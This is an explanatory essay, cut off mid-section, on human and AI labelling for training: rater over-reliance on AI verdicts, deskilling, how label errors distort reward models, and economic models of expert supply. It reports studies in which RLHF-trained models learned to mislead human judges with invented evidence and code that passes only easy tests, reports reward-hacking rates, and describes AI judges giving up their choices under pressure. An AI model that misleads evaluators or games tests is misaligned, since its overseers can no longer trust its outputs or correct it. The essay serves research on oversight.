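In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked raters to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Each sentence's gold label was the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro, training it on human-written demonstrations. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded attempts with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of remaining attempts that agreed with this verdict. If 40 attempts remained and 30 called the sentence accurate, the verdict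 would be "accurate" with 75% confidence.

This AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. In the first wave of the study, 475 people recruited on Prolific checked the same sentences with ordinary web searches. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among each sentence's raters was right 80.6% of the time. The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for what seems to be the same vote. By either figure, a developer choosing one source of labels would have done better with the AI.

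But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure (confidence of 62% or lower), the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, while the AI was right only 60.5% of the time. The researchers therefore used the raters' votes on these sentences and kept the AI's verdicts on the other 1,638. This corrected about 30 more verdicts than it made wrong and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers chose the 62% threshold by looking at results on the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the benefit is less likely to be an accident. A bigger weakness is that nobody checks the AI's confident wrong answers. The published percentages imply about 125 such errors among the 1,638 sentences, more than the AI made on the 280 uncertain ones.

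Developers can also send uncertain cases to another AI. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a cheap, fast judge called JEV, which gives a probability for each verdict and writes no explanation. They accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence passed a threshold fixed in advance, and otherwise sent the case to a slower reasoning model. On 1,610 new pairs of answers, this was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than using GPT-6 for everything and cost 41% as much. It worked less well on pairs in which style was meant to mislead the judge, and on prose with no reference answer.

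The method also needs a good first judge. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a system came within a point of the stronger judge's accuracy on one benchmark, but only by sending that judge 80% of the items. On another benchmark, it sent 67% and was still five points less accurate than the stronger judge.

If stronger AI judges take over the uncertain cases, raters will get less practice on the cases where they were most useful in the DeepMind study. A developer could preserve some of that practice by also having people judge a random sample of cases unaided. The sample would include cases where the AI is confident, so it would also reveal some of the AI's confident errors.

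### Evidence without a verdict

The DeepMind researchers next asked whether the AI could help people with the cases it found hardest. This was a severe test, since the raters already did better than the AI on those cases. The fact-checker's output had five parts that the researchers could show or hide:

- search results, with links and short extracts
- evidence, meaning the quotations it had selected as most relevant
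- reasoning about each claim
- verdicts on the claims and on the whole sentence
- confidence in the overall verdict

One group of raters worked unaided, and eight groups saw different combinations of these parts. A tenth group saw a "debate", in which one version of the output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one. The displays warned raters that the information could be misleading.

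| What raters saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

*Individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences, from Human-AI Complementarity. The 45% is calculated from the other published figures.*

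Overall accuracy clearly improved only for raters who saw search results with evidence but not the AI's reasoning and verdicts. Raters who saw all of these did better than anyone else when the AI was right, but much worse than people with no help when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Unlike the best-known mammography experiment, this one also tested unaided people on the same cases.

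Raters who saw the AI's verdict with its confidence also did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, even though the display would have described its confidence on these sentences as low. Raters who saw only the overall verdict, or reasoning without verdicts, scored lower than unaided raters in these cases too. Those differences could be due to chance, but the results do not show that a verdict alone is safe.

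Evidence probably helps because it saves raters some of the searching and leaves the conclusion to them. A quotation can be useful even when the AI has misread it. For example, a rater who sees that a source gives 58.8 milligrams of vitamin C per 100 grams of strawberries can compare that figure with the sentence being checked. But a written argument for the wrong verdict gives the rater a reason to stop checking.

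The debate group showed no over-reliance on the AI, but gained nothing when it was right. The group's overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unaided raters. The debate display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and the researchers suspect many people ignored it.

A bonus for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance either. In another set of experiments, the researchers offered to double the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus. Raters shown evidence no longer did clearly better than unaided raters (72.4% against 68.9%), an early sign that evidence might help motivated or skilled raters less. Every form of help made raters slower.

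Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between showing people evidence and showing them an AI's verdict in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to check 15 facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were deliberately wrong. One group had the full articles, another had three relevant paragraphs for each fact, and a third had an AI's explanation of whether each fact was right.

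People with the explanations accepted 86.5% of the facts, although only about 70% were true. People with paragraphs accepted 64.7%, and those with full articles accepted 71.5%. These figures and the groups' overall accuracy imply that people caught about 40% of the errors with explanations, 81% with paragraphs and 74% with full articles. All three groups were about equally confident in their answers.

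The explanations were unusually misleading because Irons and colleagues had instructed the AI to justify each fact, including the false ones, though it sometimes objected. An AI that tried to judge the facts fairly would probably do less harm. People who saw the paragraphs rejected more true facts than people who had the full articles. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, people were most accurate with the full text, although its lead over the paragraphs could be due to chance. Evidence is useful only if it includes what the rater needs, and an AI can choose the wrong evidence to show.

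### When the raters improved

To see how evidence would affect the whole set of labels, the DeepMind researchers collected more ratings on the uncertain sentences from people who saw the search results and evidence. A majority vote among these raters was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. About three-quarters of the remaining errors were on sentences where the AI had been confident.

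The gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may exaggerate the benefit of evidence. The unaided ratings came from the first wave, but this wave was open to people from all the earlier experiments, so some had already practised. The previous wave's comparison among separate groups is more reliable, and evidence helped there too.

In a later wave, the researchers tested unaided and assisted raters at the same time, again drawing on the whole pool. Individual unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided accuracy rose from 67.3% in the previous wave to 74.1%.

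| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Overall accuracy, earlier waves | Overall accuracy, later wave |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Unaided raters | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Raters with search results and evidence | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | no figure | 89.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | no figure | 88.9% |

*Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, with the AI judging the other 1,638. Raters' answers are majority votes.*

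Evidence no longer made a clear difference. The fullest help, which included verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI's verdicts on these sentences were no better than before, and raters now lost more accuracy by deferring to them. Practised raters may also have become good enough at searching that the AI's selected quotations added little.

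The improvement looks smaller in the majority votes. Unaided raters' votes were right on 85.8% of all the sentences in the later wave, compared with either 80.6% or 84.7% in the first (the paper gives both figures). The votes are hard to compare because the later ones combined an average of 3.6 ratings per sentence and the earlier ones 5.5. The rise in individual accuracy is therefore better evidence that raters improved.

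A developer cannot assume that assistance that helps new raters will keep helping, because both the raters and the AI will change. Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old, and ordinary raters would probably outperform a current model on fewer sentences. To know whether assistance is still worthwhile, the developer would have to keep testing some raters without it.

### Did assisted work affect the raters' own skill?

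Many raters in the pool had done AI-assisted fact-checking between the first and later waves, and the pool's unaided accuracy still rose. This is evidence against the idea that a little assisted work quickly makes raters less accurate on their own. It is much weaker evidence about people who work with AI every day for years. In the experiment with ten groups, raters checked an average of about 36 sentences each, over at most three hours.

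The rise also does not show that assisted work was harmless, because the raters might have improved more without AI. The study had no comparison group that worked unaided throughout. People could join several experiments in the later wave, so even the "unaided" raters may have had help at other times. Some raters had also practised on fact-checking tasks for other Google DeepMind teams. The published figures are averages for whoever took part, so accuracy could have risen partly because weaker raters left.

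In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested people after AI help had ended. They randomly assigned 640 people in the United States to one of three groups. The first checked news claims with an AI system that gave a verdict and supporting sources. The second checked claims by exploring evidence with the system's guidance, but got no verdict. The third read unrelated news. Immediately afterwards, both AI groups judged about 84% of claims correctly, compared with 59.1% for the third group.

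About ten days later, participants judged new claims without the system. The group that had received verdicts got 60.8% right, the group that had explored evidence got 58.7%, and the news readers got 61.4%. These differences could easily be due to chance. One session with the AI had not taught people to check claims or made them noticeably worse at it, whether or not it gave verdicts. Evidence-only help may therefore prevent over-reliance without building any skill.

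A fourth group of 321 people, who had searched for information on their own, scored 77.1% on the new claims. This is weak evidence that the AI users would have learned more by doing the work themselves, because Churina and colleagues recruited the group later, without random assignment, and only 45.8% of its members came back for the second test, compared with 67 to 75% in the other groups. The group scored 16 points higher than the news readers, which would be a surprisingly large gain from a few minutes of ordinary searching. The more diligent people may have been the ones who returned.

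Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people over a month. In each of three sessions, participants judged news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy was about 21 points higher with the chatbot, but their unassisted accuracy on the new items fell 15.3 points from the first session to the last.

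The judgements people made at the start of each session suggest that this decline may not be a lasting loss of skill. Performance on these fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the interval runs from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, which includes no change. Rani and colleagues suggest that people were tired or had become briefly dependent on the chatbot after using it. The study had no group without AI, so boredom with the task could also explain the decline.

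### An experiment on raters' skill

No known study has randomly assigned raters to work with or without AI for months and then compared their unaided skill. Such a study would be feasible with a rater pool like the one DeepMind used.

Researchers would first test all raters without AI, then randomly assign them to receive no AI help, evidence only, or evidence with reasoning and verdicts. All three groups would check the same number of items for the same pay and get the same feedback. Raters could not switch groups, and researchers would record any similar work that raters did elsewhere. The assisted work would have to fill a large part of the raters' working week for several months, because a few hours are unlikely to weaken a skill.

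Every few weeks, all the raters would take an unaided test on new items of similar difficulty. The month-long chatbot study gives a good reason to hold these tests at the start of a session, when the raters are fresh. A second test straight after the day's work would show any temporary effect. The tests would need supervision to stop raters consulting a chatbot, and a bonus for correct answers would make low scores less likely to reflect lack of effort.

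The tests should include many items that the AI gets wrong, because an average score could hide a decline in catching these errors.

A study would need to analyze experienced raters and newcomers separately to distinguish deskilling from failure to learn. Newcomers with AI help might improve but still end up less skilled than newcomers without it. The DeepMind study could not have detected this, because every group in it might have been improving.

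After a few months, the researchers could take AI help away from half of each assisted group, much as Wang and Baiocchi propose. If those raters' performance recovered within days, that would suggest the problem was effort or habits rather than lost skill.

The experiment would not need to be very large. Suppose each test had 100 items and raters' scores had a standard deviation of nine points, though the nine is only a guess. About 80 raters in each group would then give an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference, and adjusting for their first scores would reduce the number needed. The later DeepMind experiments averaged 471 participants each. Keeping raters for months would be harder than recruiting them, and researchers would have to check whether the raters who left one group were weaker than those who left another.

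The experiment would also need gold labels from people who had not relied on the same AI. The DeepMind researchers expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, so the experiment would be easier to run now than in a few years.

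## What labelling errors do to a trained model

An experiment of that kind could show that raters had lost skill, but not how much their labels would then harm a model. That harm depends on how many mistakes raters make and on whether they make the same ones.

### Turning choices into scores

Developers usually turn raters' choices into reward scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

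P(rater prefers A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance that raters choose A, and a gap of 2.20 in A's favour gives 90%. Training applies the formula in reverse. If raters choose A 90% of the time, the reward model should learn a gap of ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.20.

Now suppose that raters record the wrong answer on a random share e of the pairs, and that without these slips they would choose A with probability p. A wins in the labels if a rater prefers A and records it correctly, or prefers B and slips:

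observed rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

| Share of labels flipped (e) | How often A wins in the labels | Inferred reward gap | Labels needed, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 times |

*Worked example for p = 0.9. The last column uses the rule of thumb explained below.*

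If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the errors multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e, so A stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. Detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many labels, so the number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². This rule works best for pairs on which raters are almost evenly divided. When raters clearly prefer one option, errors increase the number of labels needed by a larger factor, but far fewer are needed to begin with.

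A developer can therefore mostly make up for random errors by collecting more labels. If deskilling doubled the raters' random error rate from 10% to 20%, the developer would need about 78% more labels. A developer who knows the error rate can also reverse the formula to recover p. Hidden gold labels provide an estimate of that rate, as long as the gold labels are right.

Without such a correction, more labels won't restore the size of the gaps, and the larger gaps shrink most. When 20% of labels are wrong, the gap for a pair that raters would judge 99 to 1 falls from 4.60 to 1.35, while the gap for a pair they would judge 60 to 40 falls from 0.41 to 0.24. The first gap goes from 11 times the size of the second to less than six times. The reward model still ranks both pairs correctly, but it scores a terrible answer only moderately below a clumsy one, which matters when reducing one fault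 in training makes another worse.

### How far voting helps

Developers can also ask several people about the same pair and take the majority answer. If five raters are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time. If each rater's accuracy falls 10 points to 65%, the majority's accuracy falls 13 points to 76.5%, and the developer would need 17 such raters to get back to 89.6%.

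Voting is much less effective against errors that raters share. Suppose the five 75% raters all follow the same wrong AI suggestion on one item in ten and judge the rest independently. Their majority vote is then right on 89.6% of the other items, or 80.7% of all items. Adding more such raters can't raise the overall figure above 90%. The raters will also agree with each other more than before, as Schroeder's annotators did once they could see GPT-4's labels, so the data will look better.

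In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, majority votes of about five raters raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.7% at most, which is less than the calculation for independent raters predicts. Shared errors could explain the shortfall, but so could differences in difficulty between sentences. If raters were right 95% of the time on half the sentences and 55% of the time on the other half, their average accuracy would still be 75%. The majority of five independent votes would then be right on 99.9% of the easy sentences and 59.3% of the hard ones, or 79.6% overall, with no shared errors.

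The two explanations call for different remedies. Adding raters will slowly improve the majority vote on a sentence that 55% of people judge correctly. If only 40% judge it correctly, a majority of five raters is right 32% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that figure. To find out which kind of sentence is common, a developer has to compare the votes with answers from someone more knowledgeable.

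### Why consistent errors are worse

Random errors are unrelated to what an answer contains, so a reward model can learn little from them except noise. Consistent errors form a pattern that the model can learn. Suppose raters' choices imply that being correct is worth 1.0 in reward and that quoting a statistic is worth 0.5, whether or not the statistic is real. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would prefer a wrong answer with one statistic to a correct answer with none 38% of the time. If the reward for each statistic is added to the total, they would prefer a wrong answer with three statistics 62% of the time.

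During reinforcement learning, a model that can't answer a question can't earn the 1.0 for a correct answer, but it can always earn the 0.5 bonus by adding statistics. Invented statistics could therefore become common in the trained model's answers even if they were rare in the answers that raters labelled. Buying more labels from the same raters would only give a more precise estimate of the bonus.

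*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this happening with real raters. The models in the study had about seven billion parameters and are now mainly of historical interest, but few other studies have tested people on a model's outputs both before and after RLHF.

One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements that people with no time limit had made of similar arguments, and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that reviewers typically checked a program with two or three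 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests supplied with each problem. Problems came with an average of 34 tests.

The researchers then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned a bonus for correct judgements.

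| Task and source of reward | Change in approval after RLHF | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed human judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

*Results before and after RLHF, from Wen and colleagues. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.*

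The outputs became barely more correct. In the first reading condition, people made more wrong judgements than they would have by tossing a coin. They used the full three minutes for both models' answers and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't trying less hard.

The trained models had become better at appearing correct. In the reading task, the later model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, such as economic figures with a source attached. In the programming task, it wrote tangled code that reviewers struggled to follow, so they relied on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 27% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but it often failed the first test a reviewer wrote.

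When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The same raters judged worse in this experiment because the outputs had changed, not because the raters had lost skill. Deskilling is a separate cause of bad labels, but the two could reinforce each other. The programming reward simulated a reviewer who runs only a couple of easy tests, which is roughly how someone who could no longer follow the code would have to work. But the study didn't compare raters of different ability, so nobody knows how much more a model would learn to mislead weaker ones. It also used small models and tight time limits, and raters judged only whether each output was right or wrong.

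### Flipping labels on purpose

The most direct recent evidence on random errors comes from the second half of Wu's study, whose first half showed that people often failed to notice swapped preferences. Wu trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion, on Anthropic's public preference dataset after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels.

Reversing labels left the reward models' rankings mostly intact but shrank the gaps between rewards, much as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. With 10% of the labels reversed, the share of pairs that a reward model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model still ranked over 61% correctly with 30% reversed. But its average reward gap had halved by the time 16% of the labels were reversed, and the larger model's had halved when 33% were reversed. The formula predicts that every gap will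 have at least halved once a quarter of the labels are wrong, but a trained network only approximates the formula, so the larger model's average gap could shrink more slowly.

Developers commonly check a reward model by measuring the share of pairs it ranks correctly, so they could easily miss this damage. Wu found that statistical tests could detect labelling errors even when only 10% of labels were wrong. However, the tests require either several reward models trained for comparison or one trained on labels known to be clean, and developers seldom have either.

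Wu then tested whether the damage affected which answers the reward models selected. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from increasingly large groups of them. Wu used the reward model trained on the original labels to evaluate the selected answers. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selected answers improved on a random choice, and with 50% reversed they were no better than random. Every reward model trained on reversed labels still gave its selected answers higher scores as the groups grew.

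Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which answer is better, so the result at 50% is less alarming than it sounds. The decline at lower error rates is more relevant, but the judge was another reward model, trained on labels that people often disagree with. Wu also did not use the corrupted rewards to train any language model with RLHF.

Reward models trained on bad labels also relied more on answer length, a surface feature. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were reversed, which left no useful signal. Training against such a reward would probably produce longer answers, so even random errors can have a consistent effect.

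Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively, based on the reward gap between the two responses. Reversing the pairs with the largest gaps left the signal mostly intact, while reversing those with the smallest gaps almost destroyed it. Wu's explanation is that close calls contribute most to what a reward model learns. Raters who were losing skill would probably start making mistakes on close calls, so a modest decline in skill might do more damage than the error rate suggests. However, this test reversed every label in the chosen group, and even bad raters would get many close calls right.

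Wu cites earlier work in which reward models seemed to tolerate random flips in up to 30 or 40% of labels. That is reassuring about careless clicking, but much less so about mistakes with a common cause, such as a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. According to Wu, nobody had noticed it until someone inspected the data by hand, months after its release.

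### Do developers still need human labels?

A fair objection is that human labels no longer matter much for a good deal of current training. Developers increasingly use AI feedback, in which a model does the labelling, and they reward answers that a program can check.

It holds best in mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Raters don't have to judge whether the proof is convincing. People do have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove, but that takes far less work than checking the proof.

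For some safety research, Anthropic has built AI agents that search for ways to correct known faults in small models, and it tests each fix against an objective benchmark. Anthropic contrasts this with tasks that are hard to supervise, and cites a warning that flawed human judgement on those tasks could let an automated researcher's errors through.

Code is a more mixed case. Good tests can replace a reviewer, but the programs in Wen's experiment passed easy tests without being correct. Exploiting such loopholes is called reward hacking, and current models differ greatly in how often they do it. The safety company Gray Swan measured it in 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a model might exploit the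 tests, someone good at reading code still has to check its work.

AI feedback is cheap, and the AI judge may well be more accurate than the average rater, as DeepMind's fact-checker was. But a single judge labelling a million pairs repeats the same kinds of mistakes throughout. In the voting example, this is equivalent to a group in which everyone follows the same suggestion on every item. For training, a judge that is wrong in the same way on 12% of pairs could be worse than a crowd that is wrong at random on 25%, because four times as many labels would cancel the crowd's errors, but no number of extra labels would cancel the judge's. Real crowds also share many errors, so the choice is closer in practice.

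Wu found that many AI judges abandon their choices under pressure. Fifteen models chose between pairs of answers. When Wu then calmly and falsely told them that they had picked the other answer, nine of the models corrected the claim almost every time. But when Wu pressed them to change their actual choice, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. These models were from 2025 or earlier, and nobody normally argues with a judge during training. The experiment still shows that replacing people with models exchanges one set of consistent errors for another.

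A current model may show the same problem. Zvi's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the model as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", even where the user wanted something else. This is one writer's impression, and the same model did best in Gray Swan's test. Both can be true, because a model can score well with a grader whose standards differ from the user's without exploiting a loophole.

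### When experts disagree about the right answer

No program can check whether a research idea is worth pursuing. For tasks this hard to verify, Anthropic writes, "we have to use human judgment as ground truth". In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge proposals for new research and found that such judgment can be unreliable.

The researchers, who had between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the two researchers who had not taken part in that person's discussion.

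Before discussion, they agreed on the better of two proposals 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. If there was a right answer and the researchers made their mistakes independently, this would mean that each was right about 62% of the time. By the rule for random errors, a developer would need around 17 times as many labels from them as from perfect judges. (The estimate is very rough, since the true agreement could be no better than chance.)

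Discussion did not generally improve agreement, which was 49% across all judgements afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only among the small minority of post-discussion judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Requiring a difference of at least two points on the five-point scale raised it further. The final test contains 92 pairs that met these conditions, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. Because that estimate covers only pairs of proposals where a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference, it is a poor guide to agreement on ordinary pairs.

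Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. In recordings of the discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone did not know about relevant earlier work. Both problems could get worse if researchers relied on AI to read papers for them. But another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work on new problems, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. More skilled judges might still disagree about those, so a developer could not conclude from low agreement that its experts were getting worse.

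The AI models matched the labels between 41% and 60% of the time, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually land between 40% and 60%, so most of the models' scores are consistent with guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals were written for different research questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. On pairs that shared a question, the models tended to favour whichever proposal answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their scores on those pairs by 17 points.

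Readers of the online post announcing *TASTE* objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers had talked to each other and the models had not. One of the study's authors granted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion in that time.

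Zvi, in *AI #195*, describes a November 2026 rerun of the test that removed a shortcut. Newer models scored lower than older ones, and some of OpenAI's scored below chance. Guessing would score about 50%, so a model that reliably scores lower has a consistent preference opposed to the researchers', and using it to label proposals would train other models toward that preference. Zvi suggests that the models may have a different philosophy of research. The test can't show who is right, because its labels come from ten people's opinions.

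Models do much better when results can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured skill at designing experiments by how much computing a participant needed to reach a given score. The same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone on eight open-ended AI research tasks, so only the choice of experiments affected the result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. But Sherburn gave every participant a fixed problem and a score to improve, so the test did not cover deciding which problems deserve the effort. Developers still depend on the opinions of a small number of experienced people for that.

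## Economic models of the supply of expert judges

An AI developer that needs experienced judges today can try to outbid its rivals for them. The supply in ten or twenty years depends on how many people are learning the work now and on whether existing experts keep practising. Several economic models published in 2026 show how that supply could shrink even if every firm and worker acts sensibly, but nobody has measured the quantities that determine by how much.

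### A stock of skill

Suppose a person loses 10% of their skill each year, and a year of full practice adds 0.1:

skill next year = 0.9 × skill this year + 0.1 × practice

Practice is 1 for someone who does all the work unaided. An expert with a skill of 1 who practises fully loses 0.1 of skill each year and regains the same amount. If AI takes over 70% of the work, practice falls to 0.3, and the expert's skill starts to decline.

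| Years | Expert, practice cut to 30% | Newcomer, full practice | Newcomer, 30% practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Long run | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

*Invented numbers that illustrate the formula.*

The expert loses skill and the newcomer with little practice fails to learn, so they end up equally skilled. For the first decade, though, the expert is far better, so a team with many experienced people could keep working well for years after its newcomers had stopped learning.

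The real rate of decay is unknown for the kinds of judgement AI developers need. The formula also gives every skill the same rate, whereas the airline pilots' hand-eye skills lasted better than their cognitive ones. It assumes that a lapsed expert relearns no faster than a beginner learns, which is probably too pessimistic.

The same formula can describe a whole profession if the 10% stands for the share of experts who retire or leave each year, and practice for the number of newly trained people who join. If fewer people join than leave, the profession shrinks, even if each remaining expert is as good as ever.

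### Cheap to automate, expensive to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a similar stock of skill into a model of the whole economy. Its starting point is a comparison of two costs:

cost to automate a task = complexity ÷ (computing power × knowledge available to the AI)

cost to verify the result = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expertise

The feedback delay is the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running and years for an investment in a start-up. Long delays are expensive partly because the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known.

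A firm automates a task when automation costs less than a person's wage, and it can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its budget for it. More computing power lowers only the cost of automation, so more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Firms may automate these tasks anyway if other people bear most of the harm from mistakes.

A loss of expertise shortens the longest feedback delay at which a firm can afford to check work. If that limit is ten months when expertise is 1, it falls to three months when expertise drops to 0.3 and nothing else changes.

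In the simpler of two versions, the stock of expertise S changes like this:

yearly change in S = M + P − dS

The stock settles at (M + P) ÷ d, where M is time spent on routine work, P is time spent on simulated practice, and d is the rate of decay. With a decay rate of 0.1 and no simulated practice, cutting M from 0.1 to 0.03 lowers the long-run stock from 1 to 0.3, as in the table. Catalini and colleagues call this mechanism the "Missing Junior Loop". Firms automate the routine work that beginners used to do, so fewer people become experts who can check what the AI produces.

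Much of this result comes from the model's assumptions. Catalini and colleagues assume the fall in routine work instead of deriving it from firms' decisions, although firms could also give beginners different work. They also assume that checking AI output adds nothing to expertise. If people learned half as much from an hour of checking as from an hour of doing the work, someone who spent 30% of their time on the work and 70% on checking would settle at a skill of 0.65 instead of 0.3. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers got better at judging sentences as they practised, although in Anthropic's coding trial people who worked with AI learned less about an unfamiliar library.

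The fuller version of the equation is also less alarming than the simple one:

yearly change in S = δ × E^γ × (M + σP)^(1−γ) − dS

E is time spent on formal education, σ is how realistic the simulated practice is, δ is the overall pace of learning, and γ (between 0 and 1) is the relative importance of theory. Education can't fully replace practice, because someone with no practice gains nothing from education. But if theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5), a 70% cut in practice lowers the long-run stock by only 45%.

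In an extension of their model, Catalini and colleagues let experts' pay rise faster than their expertise, so the best experts cost more per checked task than weaker ones. Taken literally, that formula makes checking cheaper as expertise declines, which is the opposite of the main result.

### Experts who train their replacements

The second mechanism in the model is the "Codifier's Curse". When experts label data, grade outputs or correct an AI's mistakes, they create a record that a developer can use to train the next system. Catalini and colleagues represent this by adding a term to the growth of AI's knowledge, equal to the hours of expert judgement multiplied by the share of it that firms capture. More checking by experts therefore shortens the time until AI can do their work.

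Experts might be better off as a group if they all refused to label, but each has a reason to accept. In an invented example, a developer offers 1,000 specialists $20,000 each for labels. The finished system will reduce each specialist's future earnings by $100,000, and everyone's labels contribute equally to that loss. Each specialist's own labels therefore account for only $100 of their loss, so they gain $19,900 by accepting. If all 1,000 accept, each ends up $80,000 worse off.

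The two mechanisms partly offset each other. The Missing Junior Loop reduces the supply of experts, while the Codifier's Curse reduces the need for them, at least on the kinds of cases the experts' labels cover. A shortage arises only if supply falls faster than need. Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen because they assume an AI checker tends to make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. They also leave the Codifier's Curse out of their core equations, so the model doesn't calculate the net effect of the two mechanisms.

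### Why firms may not train the experts they will need

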